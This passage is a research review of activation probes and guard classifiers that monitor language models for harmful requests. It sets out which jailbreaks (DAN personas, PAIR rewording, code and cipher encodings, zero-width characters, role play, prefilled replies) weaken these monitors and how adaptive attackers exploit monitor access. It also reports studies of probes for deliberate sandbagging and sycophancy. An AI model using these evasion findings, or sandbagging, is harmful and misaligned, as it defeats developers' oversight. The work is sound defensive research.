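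The harmfulness signal changed little when the researchers fine-tuned models to accept harmful requests, but it was confined to a narrow part of the prompt. In a longer post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the researchers report checking the template tokens and the last few tokens of the message. Only the last token of the message showed the harmfulness pattern in every model. In a plain request, that token completes the request itself, but in a jailbreak it may belong to a paragraph of instructions that follows the request.

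### Why an earlier study found the opposite

A year earlier, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, had found that jailbreaks do weaken the harmfulness signal. They tested 25 kinds of jailbreak on four chat models, using 352 harmful requests. To find the harmfulness direction, they had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful question as a harmless one with most of the same words, so differences in topic and phrasing should have had little influence. In most of the models, activations at the end of the prompt had a clearly lower cosine similarity with this direction for successful jailbreaks than for the same requests without a jailbreak.

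The size of the drop did not predict whether a jailbreak worked. The largest drops came from two jailbreaks that hide the request among unrelated writing tasks. One of these, which mixes the request with poems, succeeded on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B. A jailbreak that gives the model an evil persona caused a smaller drop in Qwen1.5 14B but succeeded on 97% of requests.

The studies conflict partly because they measured different things. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery measured whether the signal fell, while Zhao and colleagues measured whether it fell far enough to put the prompt closer to the harmless group. In the three-number example, a jailbreak that lowered a score from 3 to 2 would count as suppression in the 2024 study, but the prompt would still be on the harmful side of 1.5. The 2024 study also used cosines, which can fall when a jailbreak adds other content to the activation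 without reducing the part that represents harm, as disguise A does.

The choice of token probably matters too. The 2024 study read activations at a tag that marks the end of the instruction. This is a template token, where Zhao and colleagues found a signal of refusal rather than harm. If the study's harmfulness direction was partly a refusal direction, we would expect the signal to drop under successful jailbreaks. The researchers knew of this possibility and repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all the tokens of the instruction. The drops became smaller in every model except MPT 7B, but they did not disappear. This is only a partial test, because the researchers apparently still read the jailbreak prompts at the end-of-instruction tag.

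Which signal survives seems to depend mostly on the kind of jailbreak. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence because it used the same method and the same tokens for every attack. It computed both directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, at the two token positions Zhao and colleagues had identified, and then measured three kinds of successful attack on Llama 3.1 8B.

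| Kind of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona (DAN) | Present | Suppressed | Strong |
| Request reworded to change its meaning or framing (PAIR) | Suppressed | Present | Strong |
| Request hidden in code (CodeAttack) | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A harmfulness probe at the end of the message would probably catch the persona attacks but miss the reworded requests and the attacks hidden in code. Surprisingly, the model complied with the reworded requests even though the refusal signal was present. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without a low refusal signal, and a monitor that read both signals could catch some attacks that a harmfulness probe missed. The attacks hidden in code resembled harmless prompts on both signals. This fits with OmniGuard's accuracy on requests written as Python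 code, which was close to chance when it had trained only on English.

Both signals returned during the reply. The model represented the content as harmful while writing it, even when it had not represented the prompt as harmful. This supports monitoring the reply as well as the prompt. However, Chua and colleagues measured each kind of attack at the token where its signal was strongest. Developers can't know that token in advance, so a deployed monitor would have to check every token, which would cause more false alarms.

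The choice of layer also matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and most distinct in the late layers. The results in the table come from layer 27. A probe on a middle layer of this model might detect a mixture of harmfulness and refusal, even if its developers meant it to detect only harmfulness.

### Role play and prefilled replies

Role play usually leaves the harmful request in plain words but surrounds it with a persona, a scenario and instructions about how to answer. In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, then put both into the same four role-play templates. Across four models, average refusal rates on the harmful requests fell from 41–99% to 0–10%.

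To see what happened to the signal, they computed the difference of means for the plain pairs, r, and for the role-play pairs, δ. They measured how much of r was left in δ:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r).

A value of 1 means role play left the difference at full strength along its original direction, and 0 means none of it remained along that direction. For example, if r is (2, 1, 2), a role-play difference of (1, 1, 2) gives 7/9, or 0.78, and a difference of (1, −1, 0) gives 1/9, or 0.11.

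When role play turned a refusal into a different response, ρ in the late layers of three models was between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request tokens, but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the template tokens just before the reply. The models had apparently represented the harm at the request tokens, but little of that signal remained at the template tokens. When the models still refused, ρ at the template tokens was higher, between 0.26 and 0.30.

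Editing the activations at those template tokens showed that they influence the decision. When Chowdhury and colleagues added back the part of the difference that role play had removed, the models refused again, in some settings every time. They treat this test as exploratory because they used the same requests to compute the edit and to evaluate it. In a later experiment on Llama 3.1 8B with new requests, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads (components that carry information between tokens) with the same heads' outputs from prompts without the role-play scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56 percentage points.

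One flaw in the comparison is that the plain prompts for the Llama and Qwen models included a short system message and the role-play prompts did not. Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, so the message is unlikely to fully explain the pattern.

These results are encouraging for probes that read the request itself, but they describe average differences between matched prompts. As with ciphers, role play could lower the scores of both harmful and harmless prompts, so a threshold set on plain text might miss the harmful ones even if most of the gap between the two remained. A monitor also has to find the request, whereas the researchers already knew which tokens contained it.

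An attacker who can write the first words of the model's reply can leave the prompt unchanged and open the reply with a phrase of agreement, which the model then continues. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) tested this attack on four small models. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 100% to 3%. For the requests that the models answered, a probe at the last token of the prompt still gave an average harm score of 0.91 to 0.98, about as high as for requests they had refused without the attack.

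A transformer computes each activation from the current token and earlier ones, so nothing in the reply can change the activations of the prompt. Kwon's result therefore shows that the signal was strong to begin with, not that it resisted an attack. A text classifier that reads only the prompt is just as safe from this attack, as Kwon points out, so the result does not show that activation monitors are better.

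The harm signal seems to have some influence on refusal that a stronger opening phrase overrides. With a weaker opening phrase, the model refused 41 harmful requests and complied with 29, and the signal predicted which ones it refused with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. Adding the harmfulness direction to the first half of a prefilled reply brought the refusal rate back to 42%. Adding it to the second half, at twice the strength, brought the rate back to only 6%. By then the model's compliance was largely fixed, although a monitor could still stop the reply.

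### Evidence before the last token

A probe that reads only the last token should miss many requests wrapped in role play if the role play leaves the harmfulness signal at the request but weakens it by the end of the prompt. Doda (2026) tested this in *Before the Last Token* on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts, and Doda tested them on new harmful requests, first in plain words and then inside known jailbreak templates. The false positive rates come from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

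| | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreaks caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest prompts flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Doda then ran the same probes over every token of the jailbreaks the probes had missed. Software could locate the original request in 279 of these prompts. In all of them, the probe flagged the request's own tokens, but its score had fallen below the threshold by the last token of the prompt.

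The probes also gave high scores to tokens in harmless text. A monitor that took the highest score in each prompt would catch every jailbreak but also flag every XSTest prompt. On Llama, the highest score in an XSTest prompt averaged 0.998, while the score at the last token averaged 0.229. The probes were trained only on last tokens, so their scores at other tokens may mean little. A high score at the request is therefore weaker evidence that the harm was already visible there than 279 out of 279 suggests.

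Doda's next test is more persuasive. It used a model of how activations change along a prompt, fitted once to plain harmful prompts and once to plain harmless ones. The score is

s = (log p_harm − log p_benign) / T,

where p_harm and p_benign are the likelihoods of the prompt's sequence of activations under the two fitted models, and T is the number of tokens. Dividing by T stops long prompts from getting extreme scores merely because they are long.

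This method caught 90% to 94.5% of the jailbreaks that the last-token probes missed, and it flagged only 6% to 15% of XSTest prompts. Doda set its threshold on plain prompts alone, so the improvement did not come from tuning on jailbreaks. But the tests did not include harmless requests inside the same jailbreak templates, so the method may have responded partly to the templates. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool rather than a finished monitor.

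The best token to read also differs between models. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* measures refusal at the last prompt token in Qwen3 8B but at the fifth from last in Llama 3.1 8B. In models that reason in writing before they answer, the written reasoning can be read too. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes one refusal direction from the template tokens and another from all the written reasoning. A probe that reads every token and combines their scores in a suitable way does not need a position chosen in advance.

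### One direction or a hundred

The experiments so far have mostly treated harm as a single direction, but the CIFR study, *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks*, found many such directions. The researchers fitted a probe, removed the part of every activation along the probe's direction, and fitted another probe to what was left. They repeated this 500 times, with each new direction at right angles to all the earlier ones. The AUROC stayed nearly unchanged for about 100 directions and remained above chance until about 300.

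The CIFR study concludes that harm occupies a subspace with many dimensions, and that any one probe may miss harm that appears in dimensions it does not read. A disguise could lower the score on the direction a monitor reads while leaving plenty of evidence elsewhere in the activation. A monitor with several probes at right angles to one another might catch it, although the study did not test such a monitor on disguises designed to beat one probe.

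The figure of 100 directions depends on the search method. In the three-number example, removing the part along d turns both averages into (1, 0, −1). A second difference of means would be zero, so the search would end after one direction. The CIFR researchers could continue because a fitted probe does not have to point along the difference of means. Their result shows that many probes can separate the two groups of prompts, which is weaker than showing that the model has 100 separate representations of harm. Some of the directions may reflect other differences between the groups, such as the ciphers.

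Kwon's results also depend on the method. The best single direction Kwon found had an AUROC of 0.73 for predicting whether a model would refuse or comply, while a fitted linear probe reached about 0.85. Kwon takes this as evidence that the decision is spread over several directions. But a linear probe also scores activations along one direction, so the gap may mean only that the simpler search missed the best one. The size of the gap is also uncertain with only 70 prompts.

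Separate evidence suggests that one direction does not fit every kind of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more uniform. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) questions whether even refusal directions are uniform, and computes a separate one for each set of test prompts. A developer who wants to detect requests about biological weapons should therefore train on such requests rather than assume that a general harmfulness direction will cover them.

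Reading more directions does not reliably help a probe unless it is trained on examples that let it learn to use them. Doda's probes already read 64 directions, but these captured only 2% to 4% of the squared length of the average difference between missed jailbreaks and plain harmless prompts. Widening the probes to 1,024 directions raised jailbreak detection only from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama and from 86.9% to 87.6% on Mistral, and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3. The wider probes were still trained only on plain prompts, so they had no examples of disguised harmful requests to learn from.

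## Do probes read meaning or surface cues?

A probe learns whatever difference between its harmful and harmless training examples best predicts the label. That difference may be harm, but the two sets usually also differ in topic, wording, length and format. If most of the harmful examples are how-to questions about crime and most of the harmless ones are requests for recipes or summaries, a probe can separate them without detecting harm.

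A probe can have a high AUROC even if it relies only on surface cues. Suppose 98% of harmful prompts and 2% of harmless ones are how-to questions. A detector that checks only for how-to questions would then have an AUROC of 0.98, even on new prompts from the same sources.

The difference of means mixes surface cues with harm. In a simplified example, the first entry of an activation represents harm and the second represents the how-to format. Harmful training prompts average (1, 3) and harmless ones (0, 0), so d is (1, 3) and the threshold, halfway between the two averages along d, is 1.58. A harmless how-to question at (0, 3) scores 2.85, so the monitor flags it. A harmful request inside a story, at (1, 0), scores 0.32, so the monitor misses it, although the model represents its harm as strongly as in a plain request.

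Surface cues cause both false alarms and misses. Researchers have mostly measured the false alarms, but misses matter more when attackers disguise their requests.

### Harmless prompts in the form of harmful ones

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset, using the last layer's activation at the prompt's last token. The probes were more than 98% accurate on new prompts from the same two datasets. A Naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, scored between 84% and 100% on the same task, usually above 95%. Telling these datasets apart evidently takes little understanding, though this does not prove that the probes relied on the same words as the classifier.

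The researchers then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt but keep the grammar and length, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. Probe accuracy fell from about 99% on the original prompts to between 8% and 37% on the cleaned ones. Every cleaned prompt was harmless, so an accuracy of 8% means the probe flagged 92% of them as harmful.

When GPT-4o reworded the cleaned prompts, most of the false alarms disappeared. The table shows results for probes trained with Alpaca, the set of general instructions, as the harmless data.

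| Model | Harmful dataset | Accuracy on original prompts | Cleaned prompts flagged | Cleaned and reworded prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Gemma 3 4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 75.5% | 9.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 79.0% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 63.5% | 0.0% |

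The content was harmless both times and only the phrasing had changed. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned instruction patterns, the typical ways people phrase harmful requests. They found a second cue, trigger words, by testing the probes on XSTest. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of its harmless questions, such as how to kill a Python process.

The harmless training data contained few prompts that looked like harmful requests, so the probes could classify nearly every training example correctly by appearance alone, and training did little to make them learn anything else. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against probes trained this way, but weaker evidence against probes in general. It also did not test harmful prompts that had been reworded without removing the harm, which is the most important test for disguise.

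The closest available test uses harmful prompts from datasets the probes had not seen. A probe on Llama 3.1 70B, trained on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from ForbiddenQuestions, caught only 0.5% of HarmBench prompts and 0.4% of AdvBench prompts. Format may explain part of this failure, because AdvBench, like Alpaca, consists mostly of commands. But the probe did not simply flag questions, since it correctly passed 94.6% of the harmless prompts in Dolly, many of which are questions. The study reports accuracy at only one threshold, so the probe may still have given harmful prompts higher scores than harmless ones.

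Even a probe on the first layer, where the model has barely begun to combine the meanings of words, was 94% to 98% accurate on prompts from familiar datasets. This suggests that the datasets differ in ways that take little interpretation to detect.

The models themselves did much better when the researchers asked them in words whether each prompt was safe. Three of them answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets. The models could evidently tell which prompts were harmful, but the probes did not capture that ability. This gives some support to self-assessment, in which the protected model judges the prompt itself. But the study does not report the models' answers on the cleaned prompts, where the probes did worst.

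### Recognising the dataset

More varied training data reduces the problem but does not remove it. *When Benchmarks Lie* trained probes on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. A probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of 0.996 under the usual method, which tests on new prompts from the same datasets. The AUROC fell to 0.912 when the paper left each dataset out of training in turn and tested on that dataset. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points.

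Eleven of the datasets were entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so a probe could predict the label of a prompt from one of them by detecting which dataset it came from. Email formatting, for example, identified a collection of harmless emails from the company Enron. A separate classifier correctly identified a prompt's dataset from its activations 89% of the time.

To find such shortcuts, the researcher used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into a large number of features, each of which ideally has one meaning. For feature j, the study computes

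r_j = the smallest value of (w_j without dataset i) / (w_j with all datasets),

where w_j is the weight that the classifier gives the feature and i runs over the datasets. If a feature has a weight of 2 with all the data but 0.2 once the Enron emails are gone, r_j is at most 0.1, and the feature's value depends on that dataset. Between 28% and 44% of the most influential features were shortcuts of this kind.

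Standard remedies, such as reweighting the examples and removing the directions that identify datasets, did not close the gap. Removing those directions also damages the ones that identify attacks, because the two sets partly overlap. Still, an AUROC of 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets is far above chance, so the probe must have learned something that carries over between datasets.

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested how much of a probe's transfer to new data depends on vocabulary alone. They built a difference-of-means probe from ten collections of safety and regulatory examples and tested it on an eleventh, repeating this for each collection. The probe and a classifier that only counted words both averaged an AUROC of 0.728, but their scores on individual collections differed widely. On regulatory compliance cases the probe scored 0.783 and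 the word counts 0.523, while on legal questions the probe scored 0.549 and the word counts 0.865. A probe can detect something that word counts miss, but a developer cannot assume that it will do so on a new kind of data.

### Harmful and harmless requests on the same topic

Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one on the same subject is a direct way to remove topic as a cue. *The Entanglement Wall* did this in the study where a Llama probe blocked 69 of 70 harmless requests. For each of five models, the researcher trained a probe on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca. The researcher set the threshold to catch about 95% of another 100 harmful prompts and kept it unchanged for the paired requests.

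| Model | AUROC on ordinary test | AUROC on pairs | Harmful requests caught, of 70 | Harmless requests blocked, of 70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 70 | 69 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 69 | 69 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 66 | 57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 70 | 68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 66 | 48 |

The Llama and smaller Qwen models were versions with altered refusal behaviour, but the ordinary Mistral 7B did just as badly. These probes mostly responded to the subject of a request, which harmful and harmless requests shared.

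The probes responded to more than the subject, since they scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 58 to 65 of the 70 pairs. That is not enough for a usable threshold, because some topics look more dangerous than others. Suppose two requests about malware score 9 and 7, and two about household chemicals score 6 and 4, with the harmful one higher each time. Any threshold low enough to catch the harmful request about chemicals also blocks the harmless one about malware.

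Changing the type of probe changed the kind of errors but did not eliminate them. Logistic regression and two nonlinear classifiers, trained on the same 200 prompts, blocked at most 21% of the harmless requests but caught only 20% to 67% of the harmful ones.

The original five probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest prompts, whereas Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40% to 80%. A developer who had tested the original five only on XSTest would have expected almost no false alarms on the pairs. Harmless test prompts need to resemble the questions honest users will ask, not just contain alarming words.

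The study also trained two classifiers on word and character counts from the same 200 prompts. Their AUROCs fell from 0.976 and 0.987 on the ordinary test to 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs. The probes' AUROCs fell less, so the activations carried information about the requested action that simple counts did not.

### Removing the evidence from the text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* (2026) tested probes for misconduct by the model itself: sandbagging (deliberately underperforming), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. The text often reveals these behaviours, for example through an instruction to underperform or the model's written reasoning. Removing the revealing tokens cut the probes' AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

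The researchers also trained models to behave in these ways without putting it into words. On these models, the probe's AUROC for bias was 0.58, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered tests. For sandbagging, it fell from 0.89 to 0.51, which is close to chance.

These results concern a model's own conduct and apply only partly to harmful requests. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon has to convey the request somehow, so the text always contains some evidence of it. The closest parallel is a cover story or understatement that removes explicit signs of harm but leaves enough for the model to answer. In such cases, the results give reason to doubt that a linear probe would detect the harm just because the model could infer it. This may be why the Gemini probe that Kramár and colleagues selected did badly on attacks rewritten as stories.

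### A careful test on encoded prompts

Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, show how many checks it takes to establish that a model represents the content of an encoded prompt. They read the activations of two guard models, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, which are themselves text classifiers. An encoded harmful prompt may get past a guard because the guard didn't represent the content, in which case it needs to get better at reading the encoding. Or the guard may have represented the content and still returned "safe", in which case better safety training might be enough.

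The researchers took 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on the same topics. They tested each in plain text and under 19 encodings:

- Twelve were ciphers or character codes.
- Two reversed the order of the letters or the words.
- Five changed the characters' appearance or added invisible ones.

A linear probe was trained on the guard's activations for the plain prompts and applied to the encoded ones without retraining. A probe trained on encoded prompts could have succeeded by using any difference between the two sets, even if the guard had decoded nothing. The probe was tested on activations at two tokens in each of 32 layers, and the best of the 64 results was kept.

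The researchers first checked whether the best AUROC could have arisen by chance. They shuffled the harmful and harmless labels of the encoded prompts 200 times and took the best of the 64 results each time, because the real AUROC was also the best of 64. By this standard, the probe could detect harm under 17 encodings in Llama Guard and 12 in WildGuard.

However, the models the guards were built from could decode only 7 and 5 of the encodings when asked to write out the hidden text. If the guards are no better at decoding, at least 10 of the 17 results and 7 of the 12 are false. Three further checks removed most of them.

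| Check, applied in order | What it rules out | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the labels freely | Chance | 17 | 12 |
| Shuffle only among prompts of similar length | Prompt length | 6 | 7 |
| Require a score above the control floor | Other traces in text the model cannot decode | 4 | 4 |
| Test on prompts left out of training | Recognition of individual prompts | 3 | 4 |

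The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, a difference that encoding does not remove. A rule that looked only at length would have an AUROC of 0.654. Shuffling labels only among prompts of similar length keeps that advantage in every shuffle, so the score with the real labels has to be higher than length alone would allow.

The control floor comes from the encodings that the underlying model could not decode at all. Whatever the probe detected under those encodings, it was not decoded content. Zhang and colleagues computed

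floor = mean + 2 × standard deviation

of the AUROCs for those encodings, and required any other encoding to score higher. If the controls averaged 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.05, for example, the floor would be 0.70.

This check removed the most striking result. Llama Guard had seemed to represent the harm in 77 of 100 harmful prompts written in one letter-shifting cipher while blocking none of them, but the underlying model could not decode that cipher at all. The researchers warn that a high probe reading with no blocking is both the most publishable finding and what a false result looks like with this method.

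The researchers had trained the probe on plain-text versions of the same prompts they later encoded for testing, so the probe could succeed by matching an encoded prompt to its plain version and reusing the label. As a last check, they trained the probe on half of the plain prompts and tested it on encoded versions of the other half, repeating this with 200 random splits. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845. The control floor could not have revealed this problem, because a probe can hardly match a prompt that the model has not decoded.

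A guard might block a request because of the words that announce an encoding, so the researchers also tested plain requests after the same announcements. For one encoding, WildGuard blocked 44 of 100 harmless plain requests but 25 of the 100 encoded harmful ones, so they excluded that result too. The three encodings left for each guard were reversed word order, look-alike letters, and zero-width characters, which are invisible characters placed between the visible ones. Reversed word order leaves every word readable and served as a control.

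On zero-width text, Llama Guard blocked 83 of the 100 harmful prompts and WildGuard blocked 71. The probe results suggest that Llama Guard represented the harm but did not block it in about 8 prompts out of 100, and WildGuard in about 7. These figures were 17 and 23 before the test on held-out prompts. For look-alike letters, they were about 3 and 4, and the range across the random splits included zero.

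The figures of 8 and 7 are weaker evidence than they may appear. A prompt counted as represented if the probe scored it higher than 75% of the harmless prompts in the same encoding, so a quarter of harmless prompts would count too. Llama Guard missed 17 harmful prompts and WildGuard missed 29. If those prompts had scored like harmless ones, about 4 and 7 of them would have counted. WildGuard's 7 is therefore what one would expect if the guard had represented no harm in the prompts it missed. Llama Guard's 8 is higher than expected, but its figure ranged from 2 to 16 across the splits. Zhang and colleagues treat both figures as lower bounds because a probe tested on unfamiliar prompts misses some that the guard did represent, but the lenient threshold tends to raise the figures.

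The AUROCs are better evidence. They were about 0.77 for zero-width text in both guards, above floors of 0.707 and 0.661, so the guards represent some of the harm in it. This does not show that the guards' verdicts could have used that information. Testing that would require removing the direction from the activations and checking whether the verdict changes, which the researchers have not yet done.

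Neither guard blocked more than 2 of 100 harmful prompts under any of the 12 ciphers and character codes. Zhang and colleagues say that whether the guards decoded these prompts is "unmeasured", because a linear probe at one token could miss content that a guard represents in another form.

CIFR could not have applied any of these checks because it had no harmless prompts in cipher. Length alone could produce scores like those He and colleagues found before their model could read the ciphers, but it cannot explain why the scores rose once it could, because the messages did not change in length.

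### Training on harmless prompts that look harmful

The most obvious remedy is to include hard negatives, harmless requests on the same topics as harmful ones, in the probe's training data. *The Entanglement Wall* trained probes on some of its pairs of harmful and harmless requests and tested them on others, where they reached an AUROC of 0.980 to 0.995. Without further training, they reached 0.930 to 0.982 on two other collections of pairs. The activations therefore contained the distinction between harmful and harmless requests on the same topic, but the earlier probes had not learned to use it.

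That is the best evidence here for hard negatives, but it does not settle whether the new probes read meaning. With the same training, a classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.955. Adding the probe's predictions to a text classifier's brought no measurable improvement. The pairs evidently still contained differences in wording that a classifier could learn, even though the researcher reviewed every pair by hand.

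A larger and more varied training set also helped. The study fitted two other kinds of probe to a collection of about 3,000 requests in 43 harmful and harmless categories, and set their thresholds on separate requests from the same collection. On the 70 pairs, the new probes caught 87% to 97% of the harmful requests and blocked 13% to 26% of the harmless ones, while the original probes had blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. On the other three collections, the new probes caught only 56% to 91% of harmful requests. They also combined the tokens differently, so the training data may not explain all of the improvement.

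*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) should not count as evidence for hard negatives, because Mitra added a notice in November 2026 that errors in the evaluation code had left the paper's empirical results unsupported. The paper had reported that varied harmless examples cut a probe's false positive rate from 80–100% to 0–1%.

### Requiring evidence from several windows

He et al. argue that hard negatives are not enough. The all-layer probe from Cunningham, Wei et al. was trained on a good deal of harmless scientific text but still raised false alarms on biology conversations. He et al. attribute these false alarms to the training objective, which gives most of the weight to the highest-scoring part of an exchange. In a harmful exchange, a single passage containing a dangerous word can satisfy that objective, so training puts little pressure on the probe to learn from the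 rest.

Their version keeps the average over 16 tokens, z̄_t, from the earlier probe but scores the exchange by

z_seq = (sum of the K highest values of z̄_t) / K,

with K = 8. Training then adjusts the probe so that sigmoid(z_seq) is close to 1 for harmful exchanges and to 0 for harmless ones.

Suppose the eight highest averages in a conversation are 3, 1, −1, −2, −2, −3, −3 and −3. The maximum alone gives a probability of 95%, but z_seq, the mean of all eight, is −1.25, which gives 22%. If the conversation were harmful, the error would still be large, and reducing it would require higher probe scores elsewhere in the text. In a harmful conversation whose top eight averages are 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1, z_seq is 2.25 and the probability is 90%.

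A second term discourages isolated spikes in harmless exchanges. It weights each window by p_t = sigmoid(z̄_t / 2), so that suspicious windows count for more, and computes

μ = (sum of p_t × z̄_t) / (sum of p_t)

penalty = (sum of p_t × (z̄_t − μ)²) / (sum of p_t).

The penalty is zero if ten windows all score −3, and about 8 if one of them scores +3 instead. The training loss adds 0.01 times this penalty for harmless exchanges only. Harmful exchanges may contain separate suspicious passages, such as a request and a later follow-up, and applying the penalty to these exchanges too made detection slightly worse.

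At a 1% false positive rate, the new objective raised the true positive rate by a relative 35.55% over strong earlier probes, so a probe that had caught 50% of harmful exchanges would catch about 68%. AUROC on the biology tests rose only from 97.40% to 98.21%, because most of the improvement was at low false positive rates.

Averaging over eight windows produced most of the gain on biology. For the Llama model, it raised the log-space AUROC from 65.35% to 78.83%, and the penalty raised it further to 82.15%. In a similar comparison on chemistry, the two changes together raised it only from 78.93% to 81.68%, a gain about as large as the variation between training runs. The method helped most on a collection of biology conversations in which harmful and harmless exchanges shared much of their vocabulary. A probe that relied on keywords should do worst on such conversations, so the pattern supports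 the researchers' explanation.

The formula doesn't require the eight windows to be separate. Eight neighbouring windows cover only 23 tokens, so a short harmful passage can supply all eight even in a long harmless document, which helps against dilution. But a single token with an extreme score appears in 16 windows, so it could also account for all eight.

Unlike the earlier probe, the new one did not flag a novelist's request for invented disease names, but it still flagged questions about how to progress in *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease. It also did worse on long professional conversations full of technical terms, where many windows can look suspicious without any harmful intent. Requiring more evidence does not help when the misleading cue appears throughout the conversation.

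### Whether text classifiers have the same fault

Text classifiers learn from the same kinds of data as probes, so there is no obvious reason they would avoid relying on surface cues. He et al. tested this by placing 64 alarming biological terms in harmless contexts such as crossword clues, spelling corrections and translations. They kept 448 prompts that no reasonable reader would find suspicious. All the probes did worse on these prompts than on the ordinary biology tests, and the performance of a text classifier fine-tuned from the same Llama model dropped by a similar amount.

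On the main tests, that classifier and the new probe had nearly equal log-space AUROCs for biology, at 82.40% and 82.15%. For chemistry, where most of the harmless examples were scientific questions, the classifier scored 66.39% and the probe 76.33%. The classifier did better on general high-stakes conversations, scoring 74.00% to the probe's 66.50%. Reading the text therefore gave no consistent protection against misleading vocabulary when both monitors used the same model and training data.

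Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found other shortcuts in guard models, whose verdicts followed keywords in the prompt or changed when the reply contained a refusal phrase, though the harmful content stayed the same. The two guards they tested themselves let nearly all the enciphered prompts through, which suggests that these guards do not simply flag text that looks encoded. AegisGuard, by contrast, scored high on ciphers, but it may have done so by flagging text it could not decode.

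Sadhu and colleagues found a more general form of the fault in detectors that check whether conduct breaks a written rule. A guard might correctly flag a company for keeping personal data for 400 days when the rule requires deletion within 90, but it would also flag the same case after the researchers removed the rule or replaced it with an unrelated one. These changes did not affect the accuracy of any guard model or activation probe they tested.

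This is unsurprising for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, which have fixed categories of harm and never receive the rule. Latent Policy Guard does receive it, and correctly identified the position of the relevant clause 91% to 95% of the time. But its verdict barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with one that permitted the conduct.

One benchmark tests whether detectors read meaning or surface cues by crossing two rules with two scenarios, so that neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the verdict. For example, one rule requires a company to delete records within 90 days, and another requires it to keep them for at least a year. Keeping records for 400 days breaks the first rule and obeys the second, while deleting them after 30 days does the opposite. A detector that judges only the scenario will be right half the time.

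Only step-by-step reasoning passed this test. This seems to conflict with Na's finding that written reasoning made almost no difference to a guard's score on safety benchmarks, but the benchmarks may explain the difference. A word-counting classifier that ignored the rules could solve four of the seven public compliance benchmarks that Sadhu and colleagues examined, and reasoning has little to add on such tests. A strong text classifier that reasons may therefore outperform a probe in ways that ordinary benchmarks do not measure, but it would also add the computation and delay that probes avoid.

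## Attackers who adapt to the monitor

If a monitor relies on a surface cue, an attacker who discovers the cue can leave it out. Researchers call an attack adaptive if it uses knowledge of the monitor or feedback from it. Few of the tests described so far included adaptive attacks. Researchers enciphered a request or turned it into a story, then measured which monitors caught it. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) points out that prompts from a fixed set never adjust to the defence, while an attacker who reads each response and revises the next attempt can learn where the defence fails.

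How far attackers can adapt depends on their access.

| Access | What the attacker gains | Where it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the method | Enough detail to build a rough copy of the monitor | Developers that publish their designs |
| Seeing verdicts | One yes-or-no answer for each attempt | Systems that refuse flagged requests |
| Holding the weights | The model's activations, and often an exact copy of the monitor | Open models and open guard models |
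| Training the model | Influence over how the model represents a request | Fine-tuning services and open models |

Attackers do not always gain these kinds of access in order. A customer who fine-tunes a model through a company's service can change its activations without seeing them. A developer can hide the monitor's verdicts from attackers by silently flagging exchanges for later review, but the monitor then cannot stop a harmful reply.

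### Why fixed monitors are exposed

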